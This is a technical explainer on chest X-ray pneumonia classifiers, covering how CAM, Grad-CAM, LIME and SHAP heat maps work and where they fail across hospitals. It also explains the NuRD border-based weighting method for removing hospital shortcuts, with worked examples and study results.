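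An invented network with a 2 by 2 grid and two features shows the arithmetic. One feature responds to pale haze and has a weight of 2. The other responds to sharp white edges, such as those of a metal marker, and has a weight of −1.

| Cell | Haze | White edges | CAM | CAM without negative values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
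| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The haze grid averages 1 and the edge grid 0.5. With b = −1, the score is −1 + 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The four CAM values add up to 6, which is the number of cells times the score without its constant: 4 × (0.5 + 1) = 6. This holds for every network of this kind. With H rows and W columns,

Σ M(u,v) = H · W · (z − b)

The map therefore only shows how the score is distributed across the image. If the haze moved from the bottom left cell to the top left one, the map would change but the score would stay at 0.5. The map adds information about location, but it can't independently confirm the diagnosis. A confident false alarm has a high score, so its map must contain a lot of positive evidence somewhere, just like the map for a correct diagnosis.

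Grad-CAM extends the method to networks that don't end in an average:

1. Calculate the gradient, meaning how much z would change after a small change in each cell of each grid.
2. Average the gradients over each grid. This gives a weight α_k for each feature.
3. Add up the grids using these weights, and set negative totals to zero.

Grad-CAM(u,v) = max(0, Σ_k α_k · A_k(u,v))

In a network that averages its grids, every gradient for feature k equals w_k / (H · W). Grad-CAM is then the CAM with its negative values set to zero, divided by the number of cells. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) checked this on eight NIH films. After rescaling, the two maps differed by less than 0.00002, while the highest value was 31.25.

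Grad-CAM can hide a shortcut by dropping the negative values. In the invented example, the white edges lower the pneumonia score, but Grad-CAM leaves their cell blank. Likewise, if an outpatient clinic's side marker lowers a classifier's pneumonia score, Grad-CAM won't show the marker on the pneumonia map.

Grad-CAM can also color areas that the network doesn't use. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a network that could not use the lower part of the image and still found positive heat-map values there. They report that most methods in the CAM family can do the same.

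### LIME and SHAP

LIME uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. It divides the film into patches of similar neighboring pixels, hides random combinations of them and runs the classifier on each altered film. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the classifier's score from which patches were visible. Each patch's weight in the formula is its value on the map. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 altered films for each map and filled the hidden patches with zeros, so LIME has the same problem with unnatural images as the masking tests.

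SHAP compares the film with a set of reference films and divides the difference between the film's score and the average reference score among the pixels, following rules for fair sharing. Calculating the shares exactly would take far too long, so Chapagai and colleagues estimated them from gradients, with 50 NIH films as the reference. A different reference set can give a different map.

### Measuring how much of a map lies on the chest

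To compare thousands of maps, Chapagai and colleagues reduced each one to a single number, its anatomical enrichment:

enrichment = (share of the map's total value inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

For example, if 80% of the attribution lies in a chest region that covers half the image, enrichment is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. An evenly colored map always has an enrichment of 1. Dividing by the region's share of the image accounts for differences in how hospitals frame their films. If the chest covered 80% of the image, the same 80% of attribution would give an enrichment of only 1.

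The researchers drew the chest region around computer-made outlines of the lungs and heart, then widened it slightly. This region contained, on average, 96% to 99% of the area that radiologists had marked as abnormal. Like a lung mask, it includes any drains, wires or scanner noise inside the chest, so enrichment can be high whether the model is using signs of pneumonia or a shortcut.

### Heat maps at three sites

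Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks on NIH films: a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, which processes the film as a set of small squares and does not end in an average of feature grids. They tested both on new NIH films, on CheXpert films from Stanford and on VinDr-CXR films from Hanoi. With up to 12 findings per film, this gave 303,768 yes-or-no decisions per network. They fixed three hypotheses in advance:

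- For the same finding, maps are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
- When a network reports a finding, the map is more concentrated on the chest if the report is correct.
- Adding enrichment to the network's own confidence makes it easier to detect errors at a new hospital.

Another measure is the hit rate, the share of heat maps whose highest point falls inside the area a radiologist outlined. On 520 findings in the Stanford films, Grad-CAM had a hit rate of 0.575 for the DenseNet and 0.381 for the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark one point per finding, reached 0.888. The Stanford outlines do not include pneumonia. Hit rates varied widely between findings. The DenseNet's maps hit an enlarged heart in 96% of NIH cases, but thickening of the lung's lining in only 5% of Hanoi cases.

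The DenseNet's results supported the first hypothesis. Its maps were less concentrated than at NIH for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and they weren't significantly more concentrated for any finding. The transformer's maps were more concentrated in some comparisons and less concentrated in others. For pneumonia, the DenseNet's median enrichment was about the same in Hanoi (1.77) as at NIH (1.74), but there were only 26 reports of pneumonia to measure.

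The transformer's median enrichment for pneumonia was 0.61 at NIH and 0.46 in Hanoi, so its maps put less weight on the chest than an evenly colored map would. The transformer might have mostly ignored the lungs, but the maps may be wrong. Across all findings for this network, enrichment from Grad-CAM correlated at most 0.22 with enrichment from LIME or SHAP, while enrichment from LIME and SHAP correlated at 0.51 to 0.62 with each other.

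To test the other two hypotheses, the researchers measured how well enrichment separates correct reports from false alarms. The last column of the table shows how much the AUC of an error detector changed when they added enrichment to two measures of the network's confidence.

| Network | Test films | AUC of enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | NIH | 0.484 | +0.002 |
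| DenseNet | Stanford | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet | Hanoi | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer | NIH | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Transformer | Stanford | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer | Hanoi | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Enrichment was of little use except for the DenseNet in Hanoi, and even there the network's confidence was more useful. Adding enrichment never clearly helped the detector, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 in any of the six cases.

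The detector got worse in Hanoi because the relation between enrichment and errors had reversed. The researchers had fitted it on NIH films, where reports with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the same level of confidence, so it rated such reports as more likely to be wrong. In Hanoi, reports with more concentrated maps were more often correct. Keeping only the half of the DenseNet's reports with the highest enrichment lowered the share of false alarms from 57% to 50% in Hanoi but raised it from 64% to 65% at NIH. LIME and SHAP shifted in the same direction, so Grad-CAM alone did not cause the reversal.

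The researchers think, but are not certain, that much of the reversal comes from the mix of findings. Within single findings, enrichment was close to useless at both hospitals, with a median AUC of 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. But findings differ in how concentrated their maps usually are and in how often the network gets them wrong. The published counts for Hanoi fit this explanation. The DenseNet reported "infiltration" on 195 films, with a median enrichment of 1.33. Only 58 films had that label, so at least 70% of these reports were wrong. It reported an enlarged heart on 179 films, with a median enrichment of 1.94. Since 309 films had that label, all 179 reports could have been correct. Differences like these can make concentrated maps look more trustworthy overall, even if concentration is useless for judging any one infiltration report.

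Differences in labels and films may also contribute. Some apparent false alarms at NIH are probably real findings that the report-based labels missed, and the Hanoi films include no AP views. The study can't separate these causes. It tested only one way of summarizing a heat map. No doctors took part, so it doesn't show how radiologists would use heat maps at a new hospital.

### The same box in another place

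A map may overlap with the diseased area simply because both tend to be near the middle of the film. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, tested for this with position nulls, which keep the size of the area that a map marks but change its position:

1. Keep the part of the map above half of its range, and draw a box around the largest connected piece.
2. Count a success if the overlap with the radiologist's box is at least 0.1. Overlap here means intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.
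3. Move the map's box to a shifted position, a random position and the center of the film, without changing its size, and score each again.
4. For each finding, compare the map with whichever of these three controls did best.

The test used 984 boxes that radiologists had drawn around eight findings on ChestX-ray14 films. Qiu left enlarged hearts out of the counts because a control succeeded on every film with that finding under Qiu's second measure, which divides the overlap by the area of the map's box alone. For the other seven findings, maps from a DenseNet-121 did better than their controls on two with CAM and on four with Grad-CAM. On outlined CheXpert films, CAM maps did better than their controls on three of eight findings, and Grad-CAM maps did better on three of ten.

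The test is possible to pass. When Qiu treated outlines from one group of radiologists as the prediction and outlines from another group as the target, the predicted outlines beat their own controls on seven of eight findings. When the groups switched roles, the predicted outlines beat their controls on four of eight, partly because one group drew larger outlines than the other.

For pneumonia, CAM did not beat its control on either measure, and it scored lower than the control on the second. Grad-CAM also did not beat its control on the second measure. It scored higher than its control on intersection over union, but the difference was statistically reliable for only four of the seven findings, which may not include pneumonia.

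The size of the boxes helps explain why moving them mattered so little. The radiologist's box covered about 8% of the film, and the typical CAM box was 5.9 times as large, or roughly half of the film. If a CAM box of that size contains the radiologist's whole box, the overlap is 1 / 5.9 = 0.17, which counts as a success. A centered box that covers half the film will contain many abnormalities whatever the classifier has learned.

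Qiu's counts are probably somewhat low, because the test uses whichever control turned out strongest, which makes it stricter than usual. The radiologists' boxes are also imperfect, because each box was drawn by only one radiologist, who had already seen the label.

### Overlap with the disease and faithfulness to the classifier

Even a heat map that beats its position null may show where the disease is more accurately than it shows which regions the classifier uses. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a faithful explanation identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Overlap with a radiologist's outline doesn't measure faithfulness in this sense. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) makes the same point about training that steers the heat map towards the disease.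 Its example is a collection of brain scans in which a network can predict the tumor type from information outside the tumor.

*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) describes a thought experiment in which every X-ray with a fracture has an "R" marker, every other X-ray has an "L", and the classifier uses only the markers. One explanation method correctly highlights the markers and never highlights a fracture. Another highlights random bones and sometimes hits the fracture by chance. The second method scores better on overlap with fractures, although its maps have nothing to do with the classifier's decisions.

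Qiu found a real case of this. For each film, a program covered each square of a 16 by 16 grid in turn with the average gray and recorded how much the score changed. Qiu then calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the heat map. The third method in the table, Qiu's own PACE, multiplies the CAM by a map of how unusual each part of the film is compared with the same position in 1,000 other films, according to a network trained without disease labels.

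| Map from DenseNet-121 | Findings on which it beat its position null, of 7 | Correlation with the effect of covering squares |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 2 | 0.223 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 0.205 |
| PACE | 6 | 0.154 |

Although PACE was the best at finding the disease, it was the worst at describing the classifier. It also had the lowest correlation on two other network designs and on CheXpert films. This is because half of PACE's information comes from a network that plays no part in the diagnosis. Its advantage in finding disease disappeared when Qiu used other rules for drawing the box.

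All three correlations are low, but this doesn't prove that the maps are mostly wrong. Covering one small square at a time can miss evidence that appears in several places, such as pneumonia in both lungs. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* warns that the results of such tests also depend on the size of the covered area, what fills it, and whether the researchers track the score for the predicted class or the true one. In earlier work it cites, researchers removed the most highlighted pixels and retrained the network, and several heat-map methods did little better than a random ranking of the pixels.

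A more basic check is to replace some of the network's trained weights with random ones. If the map stays the same, it can't explain what the network has learned. The maps from both of Chapagai and colleagues' networks passed, with average correlations of 0.03 and −0.13 between the maps before and after the final layer was randomized. This shows that the maps depend on training, but they could still mark the wrong places.

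### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in words. To test heat maps for such models, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, first looked for answers that demonstrably depended on a known part of the film. They asked six models whether films showed particular findings, using films on which experts had marked the findings with boxes. They kept an answer only if it passed three checks:

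- The model answered correctly.
- The answer changed when an image editor removed the finding from inside the box.
- The answer stayed the same when the editor changed the rest of the film.

Only 1,880 of about 37,000 direct answers (5%) passed. Many of the others were wrong, but most correct answers also failed. Of the correct answers from MedGemma-4B, a model trained on medical data, 34% passed in one dataset and 10% and 13% in the other two. The correct answers that failed didn't necessarily rest on shortcuts. Every question was about a finding that the film showed, so a model that tended to answer "yes" would often be right. The editor may also have left traces of the disease.

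The researchers then ran 11 existing heat-map methods on the answers that passed. They turned each map into boxes and measured the overlap with the experts' boxes as intersection over union. The table shows three of these methods and MedFocus, the researchers' own method.

| Method | ImaGenome (Boston films) | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39% | 8% | 23% |
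| Grad-CAM | 34% | 9% | 20% |
| Covering small areas in turn | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| MedFocus | 54% | 15% | 33% |

None of the existing methods was reliable. Gradient-weighted attention had the highest overlap among them on two datasets, but only because it marked very large areas, which contained nearly all of the experts' boxes and much else. Choosing better cut-offs for three of the methods helped, but they still averaged only about 26% overlap, compared with 38% for MedFocus.

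MedFocus is a masking test that draws its result as a box. It outlines 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung or the heart, blacks out each region and some combinations of them, and picks the region or combination that most lowers the probability of the model's answer. Its large lead on ImaGenome may be partly because its regions come from that dataset. On the Hanoi films, it was hardly better than covering small areas one at a time.

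*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested maps of attention, the internal weights that control how much each part of the image feeds into later steps. On 637 PadChest films, MedGemma-4B's attention covered 3.7% of the box that radiologists had drawn, less than the 4.2% to 5.2% for shifted or random boxes. In three versions of the model, the correlation between the attention on a square of the image and the effect of covering that square was slightly negative, from −0.05 to −0.17. On Hanoi films it was slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06, so the safest conclusion is that attention is almost unrelated to what drives the answer. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of 0.14 but gave the same answer without the film in 99.1% of cases, so it hardly used the image and a map had little to explain.

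As a comparison, they ran Grad-CAM on two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, and both did clearly better than shuffled maps. But Grad-CAM placed about 21% of its total value inside the radiologists' outlines, about the same share as the language models' best attention maps. Qiu cites this figure, 0.209, as a rank correlation that the new study reproduces. Because it is a share and not a correlation, the match is a coincidence and doesn't confirm Qiu's correlations.

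### Claims that a model looks at the center

Suppose a developer concludes that a classifier uses the lungs because 80% of its heat map lies in a central rectangle covering half the film. The enrichment is 80% divided by 50%, or 1.6. This is ordinary, and doesn't suggest that the individual diagnoses are right. Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet had a median enrichment of 1.55 to 1.67 at every hospital, for both correct reports and false alarms, although they used a chest outline instead of a rectangle.

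Overlap between a heat map and the diseased area is weak evidence that the classifier uses the lungs. The developer should first check whether the map responds to the particular film. One control is to swap maps between patients. If another patient's map overlaps the diseased area just as well, the overlap reflects a general preference for the middle of the film. Another control is a patch of the same size at the center of every film. Qiu's results suggest that many pneumonia maps would not overlap the diseased area better than this patch does.

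If the map passes these controls, the developer still has to hide the central region and measure the AUC, because only this step tests what the score depends on. Even then, the score may depend on scanner noise between the ribs, as it does at the invented Northside hospital.

### Shortcuts that heat maps have exposed

Heat maps have nevertheless helped researchers find real shortcuts. In DeGrave and colleagues' audit of COVID-19 detectors, heat maps highlighted the side markers and shoulders, and the researchers then confirmed both shortcuts by editing films. Wienholt and colleagues show a film that their classifiers wrongly labelled as a collapsed lung. All four heat-map methods they tried pointed to the chest tube. This single example doesn't show how often heat maps reveal a tube that the classifier is using.

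One of the four methods came from a classifier that Wienholt and colleagues designed so that its map must match its decision. MedicalPatchNet cuts a film of 512 by 512 pixels into 64 squares, scores each square separately with the same network, and averages the 64 scores in log odds:

z = (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_64) / 64

The map shows all 64 scores, including the negative ones. A marker in the corner can affect the diagnosis only through the score of its own square, so any effect it has must appear there on the map. This isn't guaranteed in an ordinary network, because each cell of its last grid also contains information from the surrounding image.

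This design is only slightly less accurate on average, with a mean AUC of 0.902 over 14 labels, compared with 0.911 for the same network applied to whole films. The exception was pneumonia, for which larger squares gave a noticeably higher AUC, possibly because recognizing it requires a wider view of the lung. The maps also located findings better than Grad-CAM, with an average hit rate of 0.485 compared with 0.376, but radiologists reached 0.814. The design does not reveal every shortcut. A scanner's contrast or grain affects all 64 squares similarly, so the map looks even and does not show the cause.

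Heat maps are therefore useful for finding features that a classifier may wrongly rely on, but much less useful for ruling out such reliance. Developers can use plain CAM, or another method that keeps negative values, to map the confident false alarms from each hospital and note any marker, tube or border that appears repeatedly. They then need to check each of these features with edited films, because the map may color an area that the network doesn't use. Even if the maps show nothing suspicious, developers still have to run the masking tests and test the classifier at another hospital.

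## Using the image border to remove hospital shortcuts in training

If a classifier uses the hospital as a shortcut, its developer has to train it differently. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed a method for this, nuisance-randomized distillation (NuRD), and tested it on pneumonia prediction.

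The border of a chest X-ray lies outside the lungs, so it should show no pneumonia. If a network can still predict the label from the border alone, it must be using something else, such as traces of the scanner. NuRD trains a network to make this prediction and gives more weight to the X-rays whose labels the network predicts badly. It then trains the classifier on the weighted X-rays, with a penalty if the classifier's internal summary of an X-ray still carries information about the border.

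### The datasets that the theory covers

Let y be the label, x the film and z the nuisance. The theory covers a family of datasets, each with its own index D:

p_D(y, z, x) = p(y) · p_D(z | y) · p(x | z, y)

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor is the prevalence. The second is how often each value of the nuisance occurs among sick and among healthy patients, for example the share of sick patients who have a portable film. The third is what films look like for a given label and nuisance. Only the second factor has the index D, so only the relation between nuisance and label may differ between datasets.

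Puli and colleagues then define a dataset in which this relation is absent, the nuisance-randomized distribution:

p⊥(y, z, x) = p(y) · p_tr(z) · p(x | z, y)

Here p_tr(z) is how common each value of the nuisance is in the training data as a whole, whatever the label. No hospital has collected such films, but developers can imitate them by weighting the films they have. The right weight is the ratio of the two formulas. Since p(y) · p_tr(z | y) equals p_tr(z) · p_tr(y | z), most of the terms cancel:

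weight = p(y) / p_tr(y | z)

A film therefore gets a high weight if its label is unusual for its nuisance.

### The weights for 1,000 films

Suppose 500 training films show pneumonia and 500 don't. Of the films with pneumonia, 90% come from Boston (MIMIC-CXR) and 10% from Stanford (CheXpert). For the films without pneumonia, the percentages are reversed. The nuisance in this example is the hospital.

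| Label | Hospital | Films | Share of the hospital's films with this label | Weight | Films × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Boston | 450 | 90% | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | 250 |
| Pneumonia | Stanford | 50 | 10% | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 250 |
| No pneumonia | Boston | 50 | 10% | 5 | 250 |
| No pneumonia | Stanford | 450 | 90% | 0.56 | 250 |

After weighting, half of each hospital's total is pneumonia, so the hospital no longer predicts the label.

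The weighting makes training noisier because it gives 100 films half of the total weight. A common measure of this effect is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1,000² / 2,778 = 360, so the weighted set is equivalent to about 360 equally weighted films. Discarding films until each group had 50 would leave only 200.

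When the nuisance z is the border, developers can't estimate p(y | z) by counting films, because no two films have exactly the same border. They have to use a network instead. But they don't need records of the scanner or the department.

### Why weighting alone can fail

Weighting removes the relation between label and nuisance, but a film may show the two mixed together. Puli and colleagues illustrate this with two measurements in place of a film. All the noise terms are independent and normally distributed:

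- The label y is a number with mean 0 and variance 1.
- The nuisance is z = a · y + noise (variance 0.5).
- The first measurement is x1 = y − z + noise (variance 1.5).
- The second measurement is x2 = y + z + noise (variance 0.5).

The number a sets the relation between nuisance and label, and it changes from hospital to hospital. The model sees only x1 and x2.

Adding the two measurements gives x1 + x2 = 2y + noise. The nuisance cancels, so the sum is equally useful at every hospital. But a model trained on data without the relation, where a = 0, does not settle on the sum. Because x2 is less noisy than x1, the best prediction there relies on it more:

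(6 · x1 + 10 · x2) / 23 = (16y + 4z + noise) / 23

Some of z remains. When z is unrelated to y, this does no harm and even helps a little, because the model can give more weight to the cleaner measurement. But at a hospital where a is far from zero, the remaining z distorts the predictions.

The table compares three models at four hospitals. Each figure is the average gain in the log probability of the true y over guessing from the overall distribution of y. A negative figure means the model did worse than guessing.

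| Model | a = 1 | a = 0 | a = −1 | a = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training at a = 1 | 0.86 | 0.29 | −0.81 | −4.59 |
| Training at a = 0, as after weighting | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.37 | −0.37 |
| Using only x1 + x2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Weighting helps a lot, but it still fails when the relation is strong enough. Puli and colleagues calculate that this happens when a is below −1 or above 5. Their calculation leaves out the noise that x1 and x2 share through z. Including it changes the limits to about −2.1 and 5.6 but doesn't change the conclusion.

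### The uncorrelating representation and its guarantee

A representation r(x) is the network's internal summary of the film. Puli and colleagues call it uncorrelating if, in the nuisance-randomized data, knowing z as well as r(x) doesn't improve predictions of the label y. The sum x1 + x2 passes this test, but the pair (x1, x2) fails because someone who knew z could subtract it from x2 and estimate y more accurately.

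A model that predicts from an uncorrelating representation does at least as well, on every dataset in the family, as giving each patient the prevalence as their probability of pneumonia. The argument has three steps:

1. Knowing z adds nothing once r is known, so p⊥(y | r) = p⊥(y | r, z).
2. By Bayes' rule, this equals p(y) · p(r | y, z) / p⊥(r | z), where p⊥(r | z) is the average of p(r | y, z) over the labels in their usual proportions. Both p(y) and p(r | y, z) are the same throughout the family, so nothing in the prediction goes out of date when the hospital changes.
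3. The gain over guessing for one film is log[p⊥(y | r) / p(y)], which equals log[p(r | y, z) / p⊥(r | z)]. Averaged over films with the same y and z, this is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative. Each combination of label and nuisance therefore contributes zero or more, and no new mix of them can make the total negative.

Guessing from prevalence is a weak baseline. The guarantee also applies only to average log probability, not to sensitivity at a given threshold. It assumes that the weights and the representation are exactly right, which no trained network achieves.

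A second result is that if one uncorrelating representation contains everything the others could add about the label, it performs at least as well as all of them on every dataset in the family. It also has the most information about the label in the nuisance-randomized data, so developers can look for it using only the training films.

### The algorithm

The main version of NuRD has a weighting stage (steps 1 to 3) and a training stage (steps 4 to 6):

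1. Divide the training films into five parts. For each part, train a network on the other four to predict the label from the border.
2. Use that network to estimate p(y | z) for the films in the part it has not seen.
3. Give each film the weight p(y) / p(y | z), then rescale the weights so that the overall prevalence stays the same.
4. Train a second network, the critic, to tell real combinations of label, representation and border from false ones, in which the border comes from another film.
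5. Update the classifier to predict the label well on the weighted films while making the critic's task harder.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5.

The rotation in steps 1 and 2, called cross-fitting, is needed because a large network can memorise its training films and give every correct label a probability of 1. Every weight would then be p(y), and the weighting would not change the relation between border and label.

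In step 5 the classifier maximises the average over films of

weight × [log p(y | r(x)) − λ · log(c / (1 − c))]

where c is the critic's probability that the combination is real. If the label and the representation together carry no information about the border, the critic can't do better than c = 0.5, and the penalty is log 1 = 0. In the pneumonia experiment, the critic got two passes through the data for each update of the classifier and restarted from new random weights every time, so that it would not memorise films.

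The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Puli and colleagues used λ = 1 and advise choosing the largest value at which training is stable and the model still beats guessing from prevalence. In their test on photographs of birds, some runs with λ = 5 ended at about 50% accuracy, no better than chance.

The critic uses the label and the representation together, which imposes a stricter condition than the definition of uncorrelating requires. Without this condition, training can get stuck on a useless summary such as x2 − x1, which consists of z and noise. That summary meets the definition because it contains no information about y, whether or not z is known.

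The stricter rule can reduce accuracy. Puli and colleagues construct a case in which a sign agrees with the label 90% of the time under one condition and half of the time under another. The best model has to use the condition, so that it can predict 50% when the sign is uninformative, but the stricter rule prevents the model from retaining any information about the condition. A portable machine whose films were too blurred to read would create the same problem.

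A second version, generative NuRD, uses artificial films instead of weights. An image generator learns to produce a film from a label and a border, then produces artificial films from randomly paired labels and borders.

### The pneumonia experiment

As in the example above, Puli and colleagues took 90% of the pneumonia films in their training data from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert. They swapped the two sources in the test data. They discarded healthy films until half of each set showed pneumonia, which left 12,446 films for training and 400 for testing.

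They shrank every film to 32 by 32 pixels and used a strip four pixels wide along the four edges as the nuisance. This leaves a center of 24 by 24 pixels, so the border is 448 of 1,024 pixels, or 44% of the film. The classifier received the whole film. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs, with standard errors.

| Method | New films, training mix | Flipped test mix |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89% | 37% ± 1 |
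| Generative NuRD | 70% ± 3 | 41% ± 2 |
| NuRD with weights | 75% ± 1 | 61% ± 1 |

Ordinary training did worse than chance on the flipped mix, which is strong evidence that the model had learned to use the hospital as a shortcut. NuRD with weights did much better on the flipped mix and lost accuracy on the original mix, as expected of a model that relies less on the shortcut. The generative version still scored below 50% on the flipped mix. Puli and colleagues suspect that its artificial X-rays were too poor in quality or depended too little on the border.

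The size of the gain depends heavily on the flip. Suppose that only the mix changed between the two columns. Let s be the accuracy on films that follow the training pattern (pneumonia from Boston, healthy from Stanford) and m the accuracy on films that break it. For ordinary training, 0.9s + 0.1m = 0.89 and 0.1s + 0.9m = 0.37. Solving these equations, and the matching pair for NuRD, gives approximately:

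| Method | Films that follow the pattern | Films that break it | Equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96% | 31% | 63% |
| NuRD with weights | 77% | 59% | 68% |

The 68% matches the accuracy that Puli and colleagues report for held-out films after weighting, which supports the calculation. NuRD is therefore about 5 points better on an equal mix. The 24-point gain is larger mostly because nine in ten test films belong to the group on which ordinary training fails. NuRD does improve accuracy within that group, which matters to those patients, but a hospital whose mix differs only a little from the training data should expect a small gain or even a loss.

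The gap between NuRD's 77% and 59% means it still predicts pneumonia more readily on Boston films. It may still rely partly on the shortcut, or the Boston films may look more abnormal.

The standard errors cover only differences between runs. If all ten runs used the same 400 films, random variation in which films were chosen adds an uncertainty of about 5 points either way. Puli and colleagues also did not report a pneumonia model with weights but without the penalty, so the experiment does not show which of the two helped. They say the accuracy is too low for clinical use.

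In their other experiments they could often calculate or measure how well a model without the shortcut would do:

| Task | Nuisance | Ordinary training | NuRD with weights | Without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two measurements, yes-or-no label | z itself | 39% | 58% | 62% |
| Colored handwritten digits | Brightest pixel | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| Water birds and land birds | Border of the photograph | 66% | 83% | 90% |
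| Pneumonia | Border of the film | 37% | 61% | Unknown |

No such figure was available for pneumonia, because obtaining one would require films whose labels are unrelated to any scanner, department or other unrecorded factor. It is therefore unknown whether 61% is close to the limit for films of this size.

### Scanner traces in the center of the film

Cutting off the border barely improved accuracy when Puli and colleagues tried it with ordinary training. Accuracy on the flipped mix was 39%, compared with 37% for the whole film. The center alone contained enough of the shortcut to mislead the network, which fits the finding by Compton and colleagues that a small central square is enough to identify the dataset.

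NuRD can reduce shortcuts in the center of the image to the extent that the border reveals them. For example, suppose that the hospital with more pneumonia cases uses software that darkens every film, including the border. The border network learns that dark borders predict pneumonia, and the weights remove this correlation. After weighting, darkness between the ribs no longer predicts pneumonia either.

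This method can't correct for a shortcut that can't be detected from the border. For example, a chest drain or the wires of a heart monitor may lie entirely over the chest. If pneumonia patients have them more often at one hospital, and the border contains no sign of this, the weights on the training images won't adjust for it and the classifier can still use the drain or wires to predict pneumonia.

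For the same reason, the result on the flipped mix is not evidence that the model uses the lungs. The experiment tested whether the model stayed accurate when the relation between hospital and label changed. A model could pass by using breathing tubes or the outline of the shoulders, as long as these were equally informative in both mixes. To find out which pixels a NuRD classifier uses, developers have to run the same masking tests as for any other classifier.

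### The assumptions

The method assumes that the border carries no sign of the disease. On a 32-pixel-wide image, a four-pixel strip covers the outer eighth of the film on each side. If the film is tightly framed, that can include the tops of the lungs or their outer edges, where fluid collects. The border also shows the shoulders and arms, which give clues to age, build and posture. Age is a risk factor for pneumonia, so part of what a network learns from the border may be medically valid. In the PadChest experiment by Sourget and colleagues, networks given only the area outside a box around the lungs still reached an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia, and nobody knows how much of this came from shortcuts. NuRD treats all such information as a nuisance and trains the classifier to ignore it, which can reduce accuracy.

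The theory also assumes that prevalence is the same everywhere. Puli and colleagues met this assumption by setting prevalence to 50% in both sets, far above the few percent in most collections. If developers know the prevalence at the new hospital, they can correct for the difference by first multiplying each film's weight by its label's share at the new hospital divided by that label's share in the training set. For a clinic where 4% of patients have pneumonia, the factor is 0.04 / 0.5 = 0.08 for films with pneumonia and 0.96 / 0.5 = 1.92 for the rest.

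A third assumption is that films with the same label and the same nuisance look alike at every hospital. This fails if the new hospital has a scanner that was not in the training data, or if its pneumonia patients are less ill. The experiment did not test for such failures, because it only swapped the roles of two known hospitals and did not include a third, external one.

Finally, weighting requires each kind of border to occur with both labels, and the weights become extreme as the overlap shrinks. If the split were 99 to 1 instead of 90 to 10, each of the two small groups in the example would have five films, each with a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would fall from 360 to about 40. Weighting is impossible when there is no overlap, as in the COVID-19 datasets that DeGrave and colleagues audited, because the small groups contain no films.

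Even with enough overlap, the weights are only as accurate as the border network's probabilities, and Puli and colleagues warn that deep networks tend to produce probabilities that are too extreme. Suppose the network in the 1,000-film example gives 99% where the true figure is 90%. The 450 films in a large group then count as 227, and the 50 films in a small group count as 2,500. The weighting therefore reverses the relation between hospital and label instead of removing it.

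Developers can check for this before they train the classifier. They should measure the calibration of the border network on held-out films, report the largest weights and the effective sample size, and train a new network to predict the label from the border on the weighted films. If this network does better than chance on other weighted films, the weights have not removed the link between the border and the label.

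### Later work and full-size films

Films of 32 by 32 pixels have 1/49 as many pixels as the films Zech and colleagues used. A faint patch of pneumonia may disappear at that size, but so may fine scanner grain and small printed text. Results could therefore be lower or higher than on full-size films.

The group moved to films of 224 by 224 pixels in its next study of the method, *Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022). It again mixed MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert 90 to 10 and reversed the proportions for the test. But it switched the task from detecting pneumonia to detecting an enlarged heart, because pneumonia detection "even with known-nuisances is not performant". That is, the method did poorly on pneumonia even when it was given the hospital each film came from.

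They also used more than the border. The network that sets the weights can take as input any altered X-ray that has lost the signs of disease but keeps traces of the scanner. The table shows the test accuracy for detecting an enlarged heart, averaged over ten runs.

| Input of the network that sets the weights | Accuracy on the flipped mix |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 65.3% |
| Name of the hospital | 81.7% |
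| Border only, with the central 196 by 196 pixels blacked out | 78.7% |
| Film cut into small squares and shuffled | 77.0% |
| Film without its broad light and dark shapes | 76.0% |
| Film without its brightest pixels | 71.0% |
| Film with random noise added | 69.0% |
| Random crop of the film | 59.9% |

The border alone gave 82% of the improvement that came from knowing the hospital. It covered 23% of the pixels, making it much narrower than in the pneumonia experiment. This is better evidence than the earlier study provides that the border can stand in for the hospital's identity, but the condition is easier to see than pneumonia, and neither study included a third hospital. The result also suggests that developers who know which hospital or scanner each film came from should use that record, and use the border only when it is missing.

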